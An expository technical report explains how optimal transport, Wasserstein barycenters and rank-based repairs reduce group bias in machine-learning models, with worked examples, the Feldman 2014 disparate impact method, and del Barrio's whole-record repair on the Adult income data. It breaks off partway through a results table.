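# Using optimal transport to reduce group bias in machine-learning models: methods and guarantees

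## How moving distributions can make a model treat groups alike

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. The distribution may describe earth in a heap, goods in warehouses or test scores in a population. Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have used optimal transport to reduce group bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model treats people of different sex, race or age. If a model's predictions are distributed differently for two groups, optimal transport gives the smallest change that makes the two distributions identical.

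The protected attribute, S, is the characteristic that defines the groups. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) describes it as something that should not play a decisive role in a decision, for legal, ethical or practical reasons. X is everything else on record about a person, and Y is the outcome the model predicts.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

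Deleting the column that holds S before training does not prevent group bias. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, call deletion the naive solution, since a classifier can reconstruct S from features that correlate closely with it. Le Gouic and colleagues make the same point and cite a recruiting tool that, according to a 2018 Reuters report, showed bias against women and that Amazon scrapped.

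The formula for the best predictor makes the mechanism plain. A model that minimises squared error without access to S approaches the average outcome among people with features X. For two groups, A and B, that average equals

P(A | X) × E[Y | X, A] + P(B | X) × E[Y | X, B],

where E denotes an average and P(A | X) is the probability that a person with features X belongs to group A. Nobody gave the model S, and yet the probability of S is a factor in its output. Where the features all but settle which group someone belongs to, one of the two weights is close to 1, and the output is nearly what it would have been with S included.

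A test score can partly reveal which group a person belongs to. Suppose two equally large groups take a test, and their scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 for group A, and mean 50 and standard deviation 5 for group B. Someone who sees only the scores and guesses B for those between 37 and 56, and A for all others, is right about 77 percent of the time. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that, in general, the lowest achievable error rate for such guesses, averaged over the two groups, is (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). For these test scores, d is about 0.55. The best possible guesses are no better than a coin toss only when d is 0, and reducing d to 0 requires changing the scores themselves.

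### What counts as fair

Demographic parity requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every protected group. For yes-or-no decisions this comes down to equal rates of favourable decisions. For a numerical prediction f, the definition in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) is that the largest value, over all thresholds t, of

| P(f ≤ t | S = 0) − P(f ≤ t | S = 1) |

must be zero. That largest value is the KS gap (after Kolmogorov and Smirnov), and it also serves as a measure of how far a model is from parity. If the test scores above were a model's predictions, the KS gap would be 0.54. It occurs at a score of about 56, with 89 percent of B at or below that score and only 35 percent of A.

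The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the advantaged group's. Parity is a ratio of 1, and a common US rule of thumb sets the minimum at 0.8. The ratio depends heavily on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, 50 percent of group A and 2.3 percent of group B pass, a ratio of 0.05. With a pass mark of 45, the same scores give pass rates of 93 percent and 84 percent, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the minimum. Requiring both groups to have the same score distribution is a stronger condition, because it makes the ratio 1 at every pass mark.

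Two other criteria take the true outcome into account. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true-positive rate (the share of people with good outcomes who are approved) and the same false-positive rate (the share of people with bad outcomes who are approved). Calibration requires predicted risks to match observed rates in every group, so that among people in any group with a predicted risk of 30 percent, 30 percent go on to have the outcome. When the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, these criteria conflict with each other and with parity, except in special cases.

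Most of the transport literature aims at demographic parity, which requires only that a model's predictions have the same distribution in every group. This focus on distributions suits the mathematics of transport, but it is also the criterion's main weakness. An employer who hires the best tenth of applicants from group A and a random tenth from group B satisfies parity. Parity can also hold for each attribute separately but fail for combinations. For example, a rule that accepts only young men and old women can satisfy it by sex and by age. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) list this kind of gerrymandering among the known limits of parity, and instead require parity separately among people of equal underlying ability. Under their causal assumptions, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, which requires that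 changing someone's protected attribute, with all its downstream effects, would not change the distribution of that person's predictions. The transport step stays the same but runs once per ability level. The hard part is measuring ability, which no transport method does.

### Transport maps, transport plans and the distance between groups

Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781, for builders who had to move piles of dirt at minimum cost. In his version, the solution is a transport map, a function T that moves each value x to a new value T(x) so that one distribution becomes another. Many functions can do this, and the optimal map is the one with the least average cost. Fairness work usually defines the cost as the squared distance (x − T(x))².

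A map must send everyone with the same value to the same place, so sometimes no map can turn one group's distribution into the other's. Suppose one group has two members, with scores 40 and 60, and another has three, with scores 30, 50 and 70. No function can turn two values into three. De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues (2024), in *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints and its consequences*, show that a map between two sets of distinct, equally weighted points exists only if the number of target points divides the number of starting points. Groups in real datasets seldom have such sizes.

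The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came upon the problem independently in 1938 and gave it a form that lets a point split. A transport plan is a table that records how much mass goes from each starting point to each end point. For the two small groups the optimal plan is:

| From / to | 30 | 50 | 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

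Every move in this table covers 10 points, so the mean squared distance is 100. Most of the weight of the person who scored 40 moves to 30, and the rest moves to 50. Applying the plan therefore requires either replacing that person's record with two weighted copies or choosing one of the two new scores at random.

Optimal plans exist under very general conditions (Galichon and Henry, 2026, *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*), but optimal maps require stronger ones. With squared-distance cost, a unique optimal map exists if the starting distribution has a density (roughly, a continuous spread with no lump of people at any single value) and both distributions have finite variance. The optimal plan is then the same as the map, sending everyone at a given starting value to the same new value. Theory papers therefore tend to assume a density and write about maps, while software that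 works on finite samples often computes a plan.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least cost of turning one into the other. The version called W2 uses squared distances and takes the square root at the end, so W2 is 10 in the table above. Kantorovich defined the distance, and Galichon and Henry attribute its present name to "the vagaries of misattribution". They also show how it differs from total variation distance, which is a transport cost where any move costs 1, however short. If everyone in one group scores 50, the total variation distance to a second group is 1 whether everyone in that group scores 51 or 90, while the W2 distance is 1 in the first case and 40 in the second. W2 is therefore the useful measure for somebody who wants to change the data as little as possible, because it depends on how far people have to move. Total variation is better for measuring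 whether an observer can still tell the groups apart.

Equal distributions require a common destination, and there are many candidates. The Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution ν that makes the weighted sum

w_A × W2(μ_A, ν)² + w_B × W2(μ_B, ν)²

as small as possible, where μ_A and μ_B are the two groups' distributions and w_A and w_B their shares of the population. An ordinary weighted average has the same property for numbers, since it minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to them. With more than two groups the sum just has more terms.

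### One dimension: keep the rank, change the score

For a single number per person, such as a test score or a predicted salary, the optimal map has an explicit formula:

T(x) = Q_target(F_group(x)).

F_group(x) is the person's rank, meaning the share of their group that scores x or less. Q_target(t) is the score at rank t in the target distribution. The formula converts a person's score into a rank, then converts that rank into the corresponding target score. People within a group stay in the same order.

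Matching scores in order, lowest with lowest, minimizes the total squared distance they move, because uncrossing any two moves that cross reduces the total. For example, if scores of 40 and 60 move to 45 and 65 in order, the squared distances add up to 25 + 25 = 50. If 40 instead moves to 65 and 60 to 45, the total is 625 + 225 = 850. In one dimension, the barycenter's score at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank, as del Barrio and colleagues note.

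The test scores from earlier show the whole procedure. A person who stands z standard deviations above the group mean scores 60 + 10z in group A and 50 + 5z in group B. With equal shares, the average of the two is 55 + 7.5z, so the barycenter is a normal distribution with mean 55 and standard deviation 7.5. The maps follow from the formula for normal distributions that Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, derives:

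- for group A, T(x) = 55 + 0.75 × (x − 60);
- for group B, T(x) = 55 + 1.5 × (x − 50).

A score of 70 in group A lies one standard deviation above the mean, at about the 84th percentile. A score of 55 in group B lies at the same percentile, so both scores become 62.5, halfway between them. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) applies the same interpretation of the formula to salaries, where two candidates with the same rank in their own groups receive the same amount, a weighted average of their two market salaries.

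Peyré also gives the cost. The squared W2 distance between two normal distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. From group A to the barycenter this is (60 − 55)² + (10 − 7.5)² = 25 + 6.25 = 31.25, and from group B it is 31.25 again. The mean squared change is therefore 31.25, and a typical score moves by between five and six points. Other ways of reaching exact parity on these scores cost more:

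| Repair | Mean squared change, A | Mean squared change, B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move both groups to the barycenter, ranks kept | 31.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| Move B onto A's distribution, ranks kept | 0 | 125 | 62.5 |
| Give everyone a score of 55 | 125 | 50 | 87.5 |
| Draw everyone's score at random from the barycenter | 181.25 | 106.25 | 143.75 |

After the repair, a pass mark of 60 admits 25 percent of each group, and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.05 to 1. Shifting both groups to a mean of 55 without changing their spreads would have required a smaller average squared change in scores, 25 instead of 31.25. But equal means don't guarantee parity, since a pass mark of 65 would then admit 16 percent of A and 2.3 percent of B.

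The barycenter in the example differs from the pooled distribution of the two groups, which is lopsided and has a standard deviation of about 9.4. The repair lowers scores above 40 in group A and raises them in group B. A score of 40 stays the same in both groups. Below 40 the directions reverse, so 35 becomes 36.25 in group A and 32.5 in group B.

The result also depends on each group's share of the population. If A made up 90 percent of the population, the barycenter would have mean 59 and standard deviation 9.5. The mean squared change across the population would fall to 11.25, but it would be 1.25 in group A and 101.25 in group B, the smaller group.

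The formula also contains F_group, so whoever applies it must know which group each person belongs to. A score of 70 becomes 62.5 for a member of A and 85 for a member of B. This kind of repair is called group-aware, while a repair that doesn't need S when it is applied is called group-blind. The rule that equal ranks deserve equal scores is a moral premise. Transport theory shows that following this rule equalises the distributions with the least overall change to the scores, but this is not evidence that people at the 84th percentile of their respective groups are equally able or creditworthy.

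### In what sense the repair is a projection

Le Gouic and colleagues call the closest fair version of a predictor its "projection to fairness". Here, fair means satisfying demographic parity, and the distance between two predictors is given by the mean squared difference of their outputs. For numerical predictions with a density in each group, the barycenter repair produces this projection. Turning group A's predictions into any common distribution ν changes them by a mean squared difference of at least W2(μ_A, ν)², the same holds for group B, and the barycenter minimizes the weighted total of these two bounds. If the original predictor is the most accurate of all, its projection is the most accurate fair predictor. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) uses the term "independence projection loss" for the error that the projection adds.

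In geometry, a projection usually goes onto a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, but the set of predictors that satisfy parity is generally not convex. The following example adapts a four-point counterexample from De Lara and colleagues. Let group A consist of Ann and Alan, and group B of Beth and Bob. One model predicts 40 for Ann and Beth and 60 for Alan and Bob. Another predicts 40 for Ann and Bob and 60 for Alan and Beth. Both models satisfy parity, since each group receives one 40 and one 60. Their average gives Ann 40 and Alan 60 but gives Beth and Bob 50 each, so it does not satisfy parity.

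The set of models that achieve exact parity is usually not convex. De Lara and colleagues prove that it is never convex when the two groups' features have densities and the densities differ. They find exceptions among finite groups, but most are trivial. For example, if seven people in one group and five in another all have different features, only constant predictions achieve exact parity, because 7 and 5 have no common factor greater than 1. Constant predictions form a convex set, but they aren't useful.

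When the set of fair models is not convex, a developer who averages two fair models, a common way to gain accuracy, may end up with an unfair one. Convexity also makes many training problems tractable, but De Lara and colleagues show that no convex penalty can be zero for exactly the fair models if their set is not convex. This is a problem for methods that add a fairness penalty during training. A closed convex set also has exactly one nearest point to any given point outside it, which is not guaranteed for a non-convex set of fair models.

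"Projection" here therefore means the nearest point, and transport theory has to establish that there is only one. It does so in one dimension, because the geometry is much simpler for distributions than for individual predictions. If we describe each group by a list of its scores at every rank, parity means that the groups' lists are equal. Averaging two sets of equal lists gives another set of equal lists, so the fair set is convex in this description. The nearest point is the rank-by-rank average of the groups' original lists, which is the barycenter.

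### Where a repair can act

Le Gouic and colleagues sort methods for reducing unfairness into those that process the data before training, constrain the training, or process the model's output. A transport map does not require changing the training objective, and a developer can apply one at any of three points between the raw data and the decision.

One option is to move the distribution of the input data, the columns a model learns from. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that if the repaired features jointly have the same distribution in both groups, so do the outputs of every model that uses only those features. The guarantee holds even for models that others build later.

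Optimal transport can also be applied to the internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from a text or image before producing an answer. The same reasoning covers everything the network computes from the repaired list alone. However, inputs and representations usually have many dimensions, so people no longer have a single rank. The optimal map for squared-distance cost still exists under the conditions above. It is the gradient of a convex function, the many-dimensional counterpart of an increasing function, but it has no general formula as simple as the one for ranks.

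The remaining place to apply transport is the prediction itself, which is often a single number, so the rank formula applies directly. Generali Lince and colleagues stress that the repair also requires no retraining, which matters when the model belongs to a third party or the training data are unavailable.

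## Repairing data one column at a time: the 2014 disparate impact method

One of the first transport repairs acts on the input data and grew out of American employment law. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) asked whether any model trained on a dataset could select one group far less often than another, and how to change the data so that none could. To repair the data, they apply the rank formula of one-dimensional transport to each column separately.

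### Where the 80 percent rule comes from

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The doctrine dates to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from selecting workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas. According to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), the Trump administration is now attacking the doctrine.

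Griggs left open how large a difference had to be. California's Fair Employment Practices Commission appointed a committee on testing in 1971, and the guidelines it published in October 1972 required an adverse effect to be a difference in rejection rates that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80 percent of the other group's, there was no adverse effect by definition. The 80 percent mark therefore began as a protection for employers, in addition to the significance test. Division 14, the industrial psychologists' branch of the American Psychological Association, quoted the guidelines' definition in full in a brief to the Supreme Court.

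In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a version of the rule in the EEOC's *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. A ratio below four-fifths would generally count as evidence of adverse impact, though a higher ratio could also count and a lower one might not. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that courts have generally not adopted the ratio as the legal test. They give the example of a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, a ratio of 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have found an adverse impact on men.

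Feldman and colleagues turn this rule of thumb into a definition, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted rigid formulas and that their definition ignores statistical significance. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object that calling a simple ratio "disparate impact" gives it the authority of a whole body of law, in which employers can also defend a practice as a business necessity. They add that popular fairness toolkits have spread both the ratio and the repair method. Their criticism does not affect the mathematics, but it does mean that raising the ratio above 0.8 does not show that a model is lawful.

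### Why unequal decisions reveal the protected attribute

The method's theory links the ratio to leakage (how well the other columns predict S). Suppose a decision rule that does not use S selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share π of the advantaged group. If it breaks the 80 percent rule, β/π is at most 0.8, so π is at least 1.25β.

Someone who sees only the decisions can now guess S, by assigning everyone selected to the advantaged group and everyone rejected to the disadvantaged group. The guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − π of the advantaged group. Its balanced error, the average of these two error rates, is

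(β + 1 − π)/2 ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

The decisions depend only on the other columns, so those columns must predict S at least this well.

The firefighter promotion exams behind the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano provide an example. According to the law firm Littler (2009), 41 of 68 white candidates and 15 of 50 Black and Hispanic candidates passed. The pass rates are 60 and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.50. With β = 0.3, the bound is 0.4625. Guessing race from the pass list gives a balanced error of 0.35, which is below the bound because the ratio is well below 0.8.

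As β approaches 0, the bound approaches 1/2, the error of a coin toss, and becomes uninformative. For example, a rule that selects 0.8 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other only just breaks the 80 percent rule, but it rejects nearly everyone in both groups, so a rejection gives almost no information about S. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

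They also use the bound in reverse, to certify datasets. An auditor trains a classifier to predict S from the other columns and declares the dataset free of disparate impact if the balanced error is above 1/2 − β/8. In their experiments, the few datasets that wrongly passed were very close to the threshold. But they estimate β from the existing data and claim that the certificate holds for every classifier that anyone might train on it. A more selective rule can have disparate impact even if the dataset passes. Suppose β is 0.3 and the lowest achievable balanced error is 0.47, just above the threshold of 0.4625. A rule that selects 10 percent of the disadvantaged group and 16 percent of the advantaged group is consistent with that error, and its ratio is 0.625. The certificate therefore covers only rules that select at least a share β of the disadvantaged group. The repair aims to make S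 completely unpredictable, which would remove this limitation because every rule would then select equal shares of both groups.

### Rank within the group, then take the median

To repair a column, Feldman and colleagues first compute each person's rank within their own group. They then look up the value at that rank in every group, take the median of those values, and give it to everyone at that rank. They leave the protected attribute and the outcome to be predicted unchanged.

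The paper illustrates the repair with invented SAT scores. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 have the same rank within their groups, so the repair gives both a score of 625, halfway between the two.

With two groups, the midpoint at each rank is also the value of the equally weighted Wasserstein barycenter. With three groups, the median and the barycenter can differ. If the values at some rank are 50, 60 and 100, the median is 60 and the barycenter's value is 70. The median distribution minimises the sum of the groups' earth mover's distances to it, which are based on how far each score moves rather than on the square of that distance. Each group counts equally, whatever its size. With two groups, the midpoint is not the only target that minimises this sum. Moving the women's scores all the way to the men's gives the same sum as moving both groups halfway, so using the midpoint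 is a further choice about how much each group's scores should change.

Real groups differ in size, so not every rank in one group has a counterpart in the other. Feldman and colleagues divide every group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members and represent each bucket by its median. With groups of 50 and 68, each group has 50 buckets.

The repair uses group membership, but the groups need not be those of the protected attribute. Feldman and colleagues mention the Texas rule that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the state university. The rule ranks students within their school, which correlates with race. Ranking people by race directly is legally more delicate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had discarded its exam results for fear of disparate impact claims, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that discarding them itself violated civil rights law.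 Feldman and colleagues call this a "circularity" that any repair needs to address.

Since full repair may cost accuracy, they also define a partial repair with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × fully repaired value.

At λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 receives 687.5 and the man with 500 receives 562.5, which halves the gap between them. Each group moves a fraction λ of its earth mover's distance to the target, and people keep their order within their group. A second version moves people only among values that already occur in the data. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it performed about as well in the experiments. Del Barrio and colleagues later criticised partial repair and proposed a random repair instead.

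### Two percentage points on one dataset, everything on another

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on three datasets. The Ricci data cover the 118 firefighters, with race as the protected attribute. The German credit data cover 1,000 people labeled as good or bad credit risks, with age as the protected attribute, split at 25 because earlier work had found the most discrimination there. The Adult income data cover 48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute, and the task is to predict from ordered columns whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each dataset, they raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured utility as 1 minus the balanced error in predicting the outcome, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

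All three datasets started with a ratio below 0.8, and the repair raised each ratio above 0.8. Full repair reduced utility from about 74 to 72 percent on the Adult data, and from about 72 to 50 percent, the level of random guessing, on the German credit data.

Feldman and colleagues suspect that the good and bad labels in the German data explain the difference, and they note that rival methods lost accuracy there too. Parity alone probably does not explain it, because anyone who knows a person's group can reverse the repair of a continuous column. Within each group, the column therefore contains as much information about credit risk as before, and a model could still predict well for at least the larger group. The small sample (about 667 training records) may have contributed, and so may columns with few distinct values, where most people tie in rank. The experiments do not separate these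 possible causes.

The Ricci data don't show who would have made a good lieutenant or captain, so Feldman and colleagues measured utility against the original pass mark of 70 percent. Any repair that changes who passes therefore counts as an error, even if the exam measured ability badly. Every dataset has a milder form of this problem because the method leaves the outcome column unchanged. If past decisions were discriminatory, the labels reflect that discrimination, and some of the lost utility may be accuracy in predicting discriminatory decisions, which nobody should want.

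On the Adult and German data, some combination of partial repair and classifier was more accurate than three earlier methods at every level of fairness. Not all of this advantage came from the repair. Even on unrepaired data, the logistic regression of Feldman and colleagues was much fairer and more accurate than the baseline from the earlier work, probably because they gave both outcome classes equal weight.

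Feldman and colleagues also repaired the Adult data for race and sex jointly, with four groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race alone and sex alone, rather than their sum. They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in each group. Their fairness figure averages the ratios of the other three groups relative to white men, so it can exceed the 80 percent mark even when one group is far below it. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6 average 0.9.

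The rank formula works only on ordered values, so Feldman and colleagues converted ordered categories to integers and deleted unordered ones before training. Deletion keeps such columns from leaking S, but it also discards any information they contain about the outcome. A developer who keeps them unrepaired loses the guarantee. For instance, the Adult data have a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife", which indicate a person's sex.

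### Equal columns can still form unequal records

Even with ordered data, Feldman and colleagues prove fairness only for a single repaired column. They repair a table with several columns one column at a time, which gives each column the same distribution in every group, but the combinations of values can still differ between groups.

Suppose each person has two test scores, one in mathematics and one in writing, and every score is either 40 or 60. The groups have these combinations:

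| Mathematics, writing | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Group B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose groups A and B take two tests, and in each group half the people score 40 and half score 60 on each test. Members of A get the same score on both tests, while members of B get 40 on one and 60 on the other. The repair changes nothing because the distribution of scores on each test is already the same in both groups. But anyone can still tell which group a person belongs to by comparing their two scores. An employer who requires a total of at least 110 accepts half of group A and nobody from group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.

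Less extreme correlations cause the same problem. Suppose both scores follow normal distributions with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in each group, with a correlation of 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The average total is 100 in both groups, but the totals have a standard deviation of 17.3 in A and only 10 in B. With a pass mark of 120, 12.4 percent of A and 2.3 percent of B pass, a ratio of 0.18. When each column has the same distribution in every group, a weighted sum of the columns has the same average in every group, but its distribution can still differ.

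The theorem therefore does not imply the ratios that Feldman and colleagues measured on the German credit and Adult income data, which have many columns. Repairing continuous columns one by one preserves how ranks in different columns are related within each group. Whole records end up with the same distribution across groups only if that relationship was already the same in every group.

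## Repairing whole records: the Adult income experiment

A repair that treats each column separately can leave combinations of columns that reveal the protected attribute. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore change all the columns of a record together. Their work appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They derive limits on the unfairness that remains after a repair and on the accuracy lost, and they test the method on the Adult income data.

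### A limit on every later decision

The guarantee depends on d, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of whole records. The best guess of someone's group from their record can be wrong only where these distributions overlap, so its balanced error is (1 − d)/2.

The same distance limits how unequal any decision rule can be. No set of records can be more common in one group than in the other by more than d. If a rule selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, it therefore selects at most β + d of the advantaged group, and the disparate impact ratio is at least

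β / (β + d).

With d = 0.1, a rule that selects 40 percent of the disadvantaged group has a ratio of at least 0.8. For a rule that selects 10 percent, the ratio could be as low as 0.5, so a small remaining distance matters most when a rule selects few people. If d is 0, the ratio is 1 for every rule that uses only the repaired columns.

The guarantee covers demographic parity but not equalised odds. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) shows why the two conflict. If both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the gap between their selection rates equals the gap between their shares of good outcomes, multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. When the shares of good outcomes differ, the selection rates can be equal only if the true-positive rate equals the false-positive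 rate. The model then approves people with good and bad outcomes equally often, so its decisions are no help in predicting the outcome.

The two-test example from the previous section, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, shows how a whole-record repair works. If the groups are equally large, the optimal map to their barycenter rescales the sum of each person's two scores and the difference between them. In group A, it shrinks the sum's deviation from its mean of 100 by a factor of 0.79 and stretches the difference by a factor of 1.37. In group B, the two factors are swapped.

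A member of A who scored 60 in both mathematics and writing ends up with 57.9 in both. Another member of A, with 60 in mathematics and 40 in writing, ends up with 63.7 and 36.3. The repair lowers one person's mathematics score and raises the other's, though both started at 60, because their writing scores differ. A column-wise repair cannot do this. After the repair, the two scores are uncorrelated in both groups, and a pass mark of 120 for the total admits 7.2 percent of each group, compared with 12.4 percent of A and 2.3 percent of B before.

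### How much accuracy the repair can cost

To bound the loss of accuracy, del Barrio and colleagues assume that similar people in the same group have similar chances of a good outcome. More precisely, if two records are a distance r apart, the chances differ by at most L × r for some constant L (mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition). Let ν be the common distribution to which the repair moves both groups. The theorem says that the lowest achievable error rate rises by at most

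2√2 × L × √( w_A × W2(μ_A, ν)² + w_B × W2(μ_B, ν)² ),

compared with a model that sees the original records and the protected attribute.

The argument starts from the best possible rule, which predicts a good outcome whenever its probability is above one half. Moving a record changes the prediction only if the probability at the new position is on the other side of one half. The added risk of error is then at most twice the change in probability, and that change is at most L times the distance moved. Averaging over all records bounds the overall added risk in terms of the average distance moved.

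The Wasserstein barycenter minimizes the weighted sum under the root, so choosing it as ν makes the bound as small as possible. This only partly justifies the choice because, as del Barrio and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives an upper bound, and another target could have a larger bound but a smaller actual error.

For the barycenter, the bound simplifies to

2√2 × L × √(w_A × w_B) × W2(μ_A, μ_B).

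The last line of the derivation in the preprint instead reads √2 × L × w_A × w_B × W2(μ_A, μ_B)², which is missing a factor of 2 and a square root. This version can't be right because its value depends on the unit used for the scores, which cannot affect how often a model errs. For the test scores from the start of the report, with means of 60 and 50 and a W2 distance of 11.2, the correct bound is 0.16, or 16 extra errors per 100 people, if each extra point changes the chance of a good outcome by at most one percentage point. The preprint's last line gives 0.44 if the scores are in points and 0.0044 if they are in hundreds of points.

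The theorem also needs an assumption that the preprint doesn't state, namely that people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome in both groups. Suppose two equally large groups have identical features, but everyone in A has a good outcome and nobody in B does. The repair changes no records, so the bound is zero. Yet a model given only the features is wrong half the time, while one also given the group is always right. The proof leaves out this loss because it evaluates a rule that still uses each person's group after the repair. Without the assumption, the bound covers the error added by moving the records but not the error added by withholding S from the model.

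### Stopping partway can leave the groups fully identifiable

The partial repair of Feldman and colleagues moves every value a fraction λ of the way to its target. Del Barrio and colleagues call it geometric repair and show that it can fail to hide the protected attribute at all. In their example, one group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other's between −K − 1 and −K. The barycenter of two equally large groups is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. After a partial repair, each group still occupies an interval of width 1, and the centres of the intervals are (1 − λ)(2K + 1) apart. The total variation distance is therefore

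min(1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1)).

If K is 4.5, the centres start 10 apart, and the intervals do not overlap until λ exceeds 0.9. A 90 percent repair moves everyone by 4.5, but an observer can still tell every person's group from the sign of the value. At λ = 0.95, the distance is still 0.5. This happens because geometric repair reduces how far apart the groups are, while predicting S depends on how much they overlap.

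Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair as an alternative. Each person's record independently moves all the way to the target with probability λ and otherwise stays as it is. A share λ of each group then follows the common distribution, so the total variation distance is 1 − λ times the original distance, and therefore at most 1 − λ. In the example with K = 4.5 and λ = 0.9, random repair also moves people by 4.5 on average, but it reduces the distance from 1 to 0.1. An observer who could previously identify everyone's group without error now has a balanced error of at least 45 percent.

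The accuracy of random repair is easy to predict. For any fixed model, the error rate is

(1 − λ) × error on original records + λ × error on fully repaired records.

The drawback is that the records to change are picked at random, so two people in the same group with identical records can receive different values, and therefore different decisions.

### Splitting records so that the groups match

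The theory so far assumes distributions with densities. For a finite list of records, del Barrio and colleagues compute a transport plan instead of a map. With n₀ records in one group and n₁ in the other, the plan has an entry γᵢⱼ for every pair of records i and j, one from each group. A linear program (an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear) chooses the entries that minimise

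Σ γᵢⱼ × (squared distance between records i and j).

No entry may be negative. The entries for each record in the first group must add up to 1/n₀, and those for each record in the second group to 1/n₁.

Their example has four people in one group and seven in the other, with one number per person. The optimal plan, in units of 1/28, is:

| | 1st of 7 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
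| 1st of 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2nd | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28 |

Each non-zero entry pairs two people. Their meeting point is the average of their values, weighted by their groups' shares of the population. The ten meeting points, weighted by their entries, form the barycenter. A person with several partners has several meeting points, so we still have to decide how to repair that person's record.

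One method averages each person's meeting points, so everyone keeps a single record. In the example, this gives one group four repaired values and the other seven, so the two groups cannot have the same distribution. The other method splits each person into weighted copies, one at each meeting point. Both groups then consist of the same ten points with the same weights.

The small groups from the start of the report, with scores of 40 and 60 in one and 30, 50 and 70 in the other, illustrate the difference between averaging and splitting. With population shares of 2/5 and 3/5, the meeting points are 34, 46, 54 and 66. Averaging turns the first group's scores into 38 and 62 and the second's into 34, 50 and 66, so a pass mark of 60 admits half of the first group and a third of the second. Splitting gives both groups the same four points, and a third of each group's weight passes. But splitting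 also puts two-thirds of the weight of the person who scored 40 at 34 and one-third at 46. With a pass mark of 45, this person is partly rejected and partly accepted, so an actual decision would require a lottery.

When the groups have equal sizes, an optimal plan can match each person in one group with one person in the other. Both methods then move the two records in each pair to their midpoint, so they give the same result.

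### A ratio of exactly 1 on the Adult data

The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page. Del Barrio and colleagues used 29,825 of the 48,842 records. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 27,325 records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The models' inputs were five numerical features: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Sex was the protected attribute and was not an input.

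They then repaired the remaining 2,500 records, applied the same two models to them without retraining, and compared the predictions with those for the unrepaired records. Besides averaging and splitting, they tested the column-wise repair of Feldman and colleagues.

| Model | Repair | Disparate impact ratio (95% interval) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 0.496 (0.437 to 0.555) | 20.64% |
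| Logistic regression | Averaging | 0.937 (0.841 to 1.033) | 21.80% |
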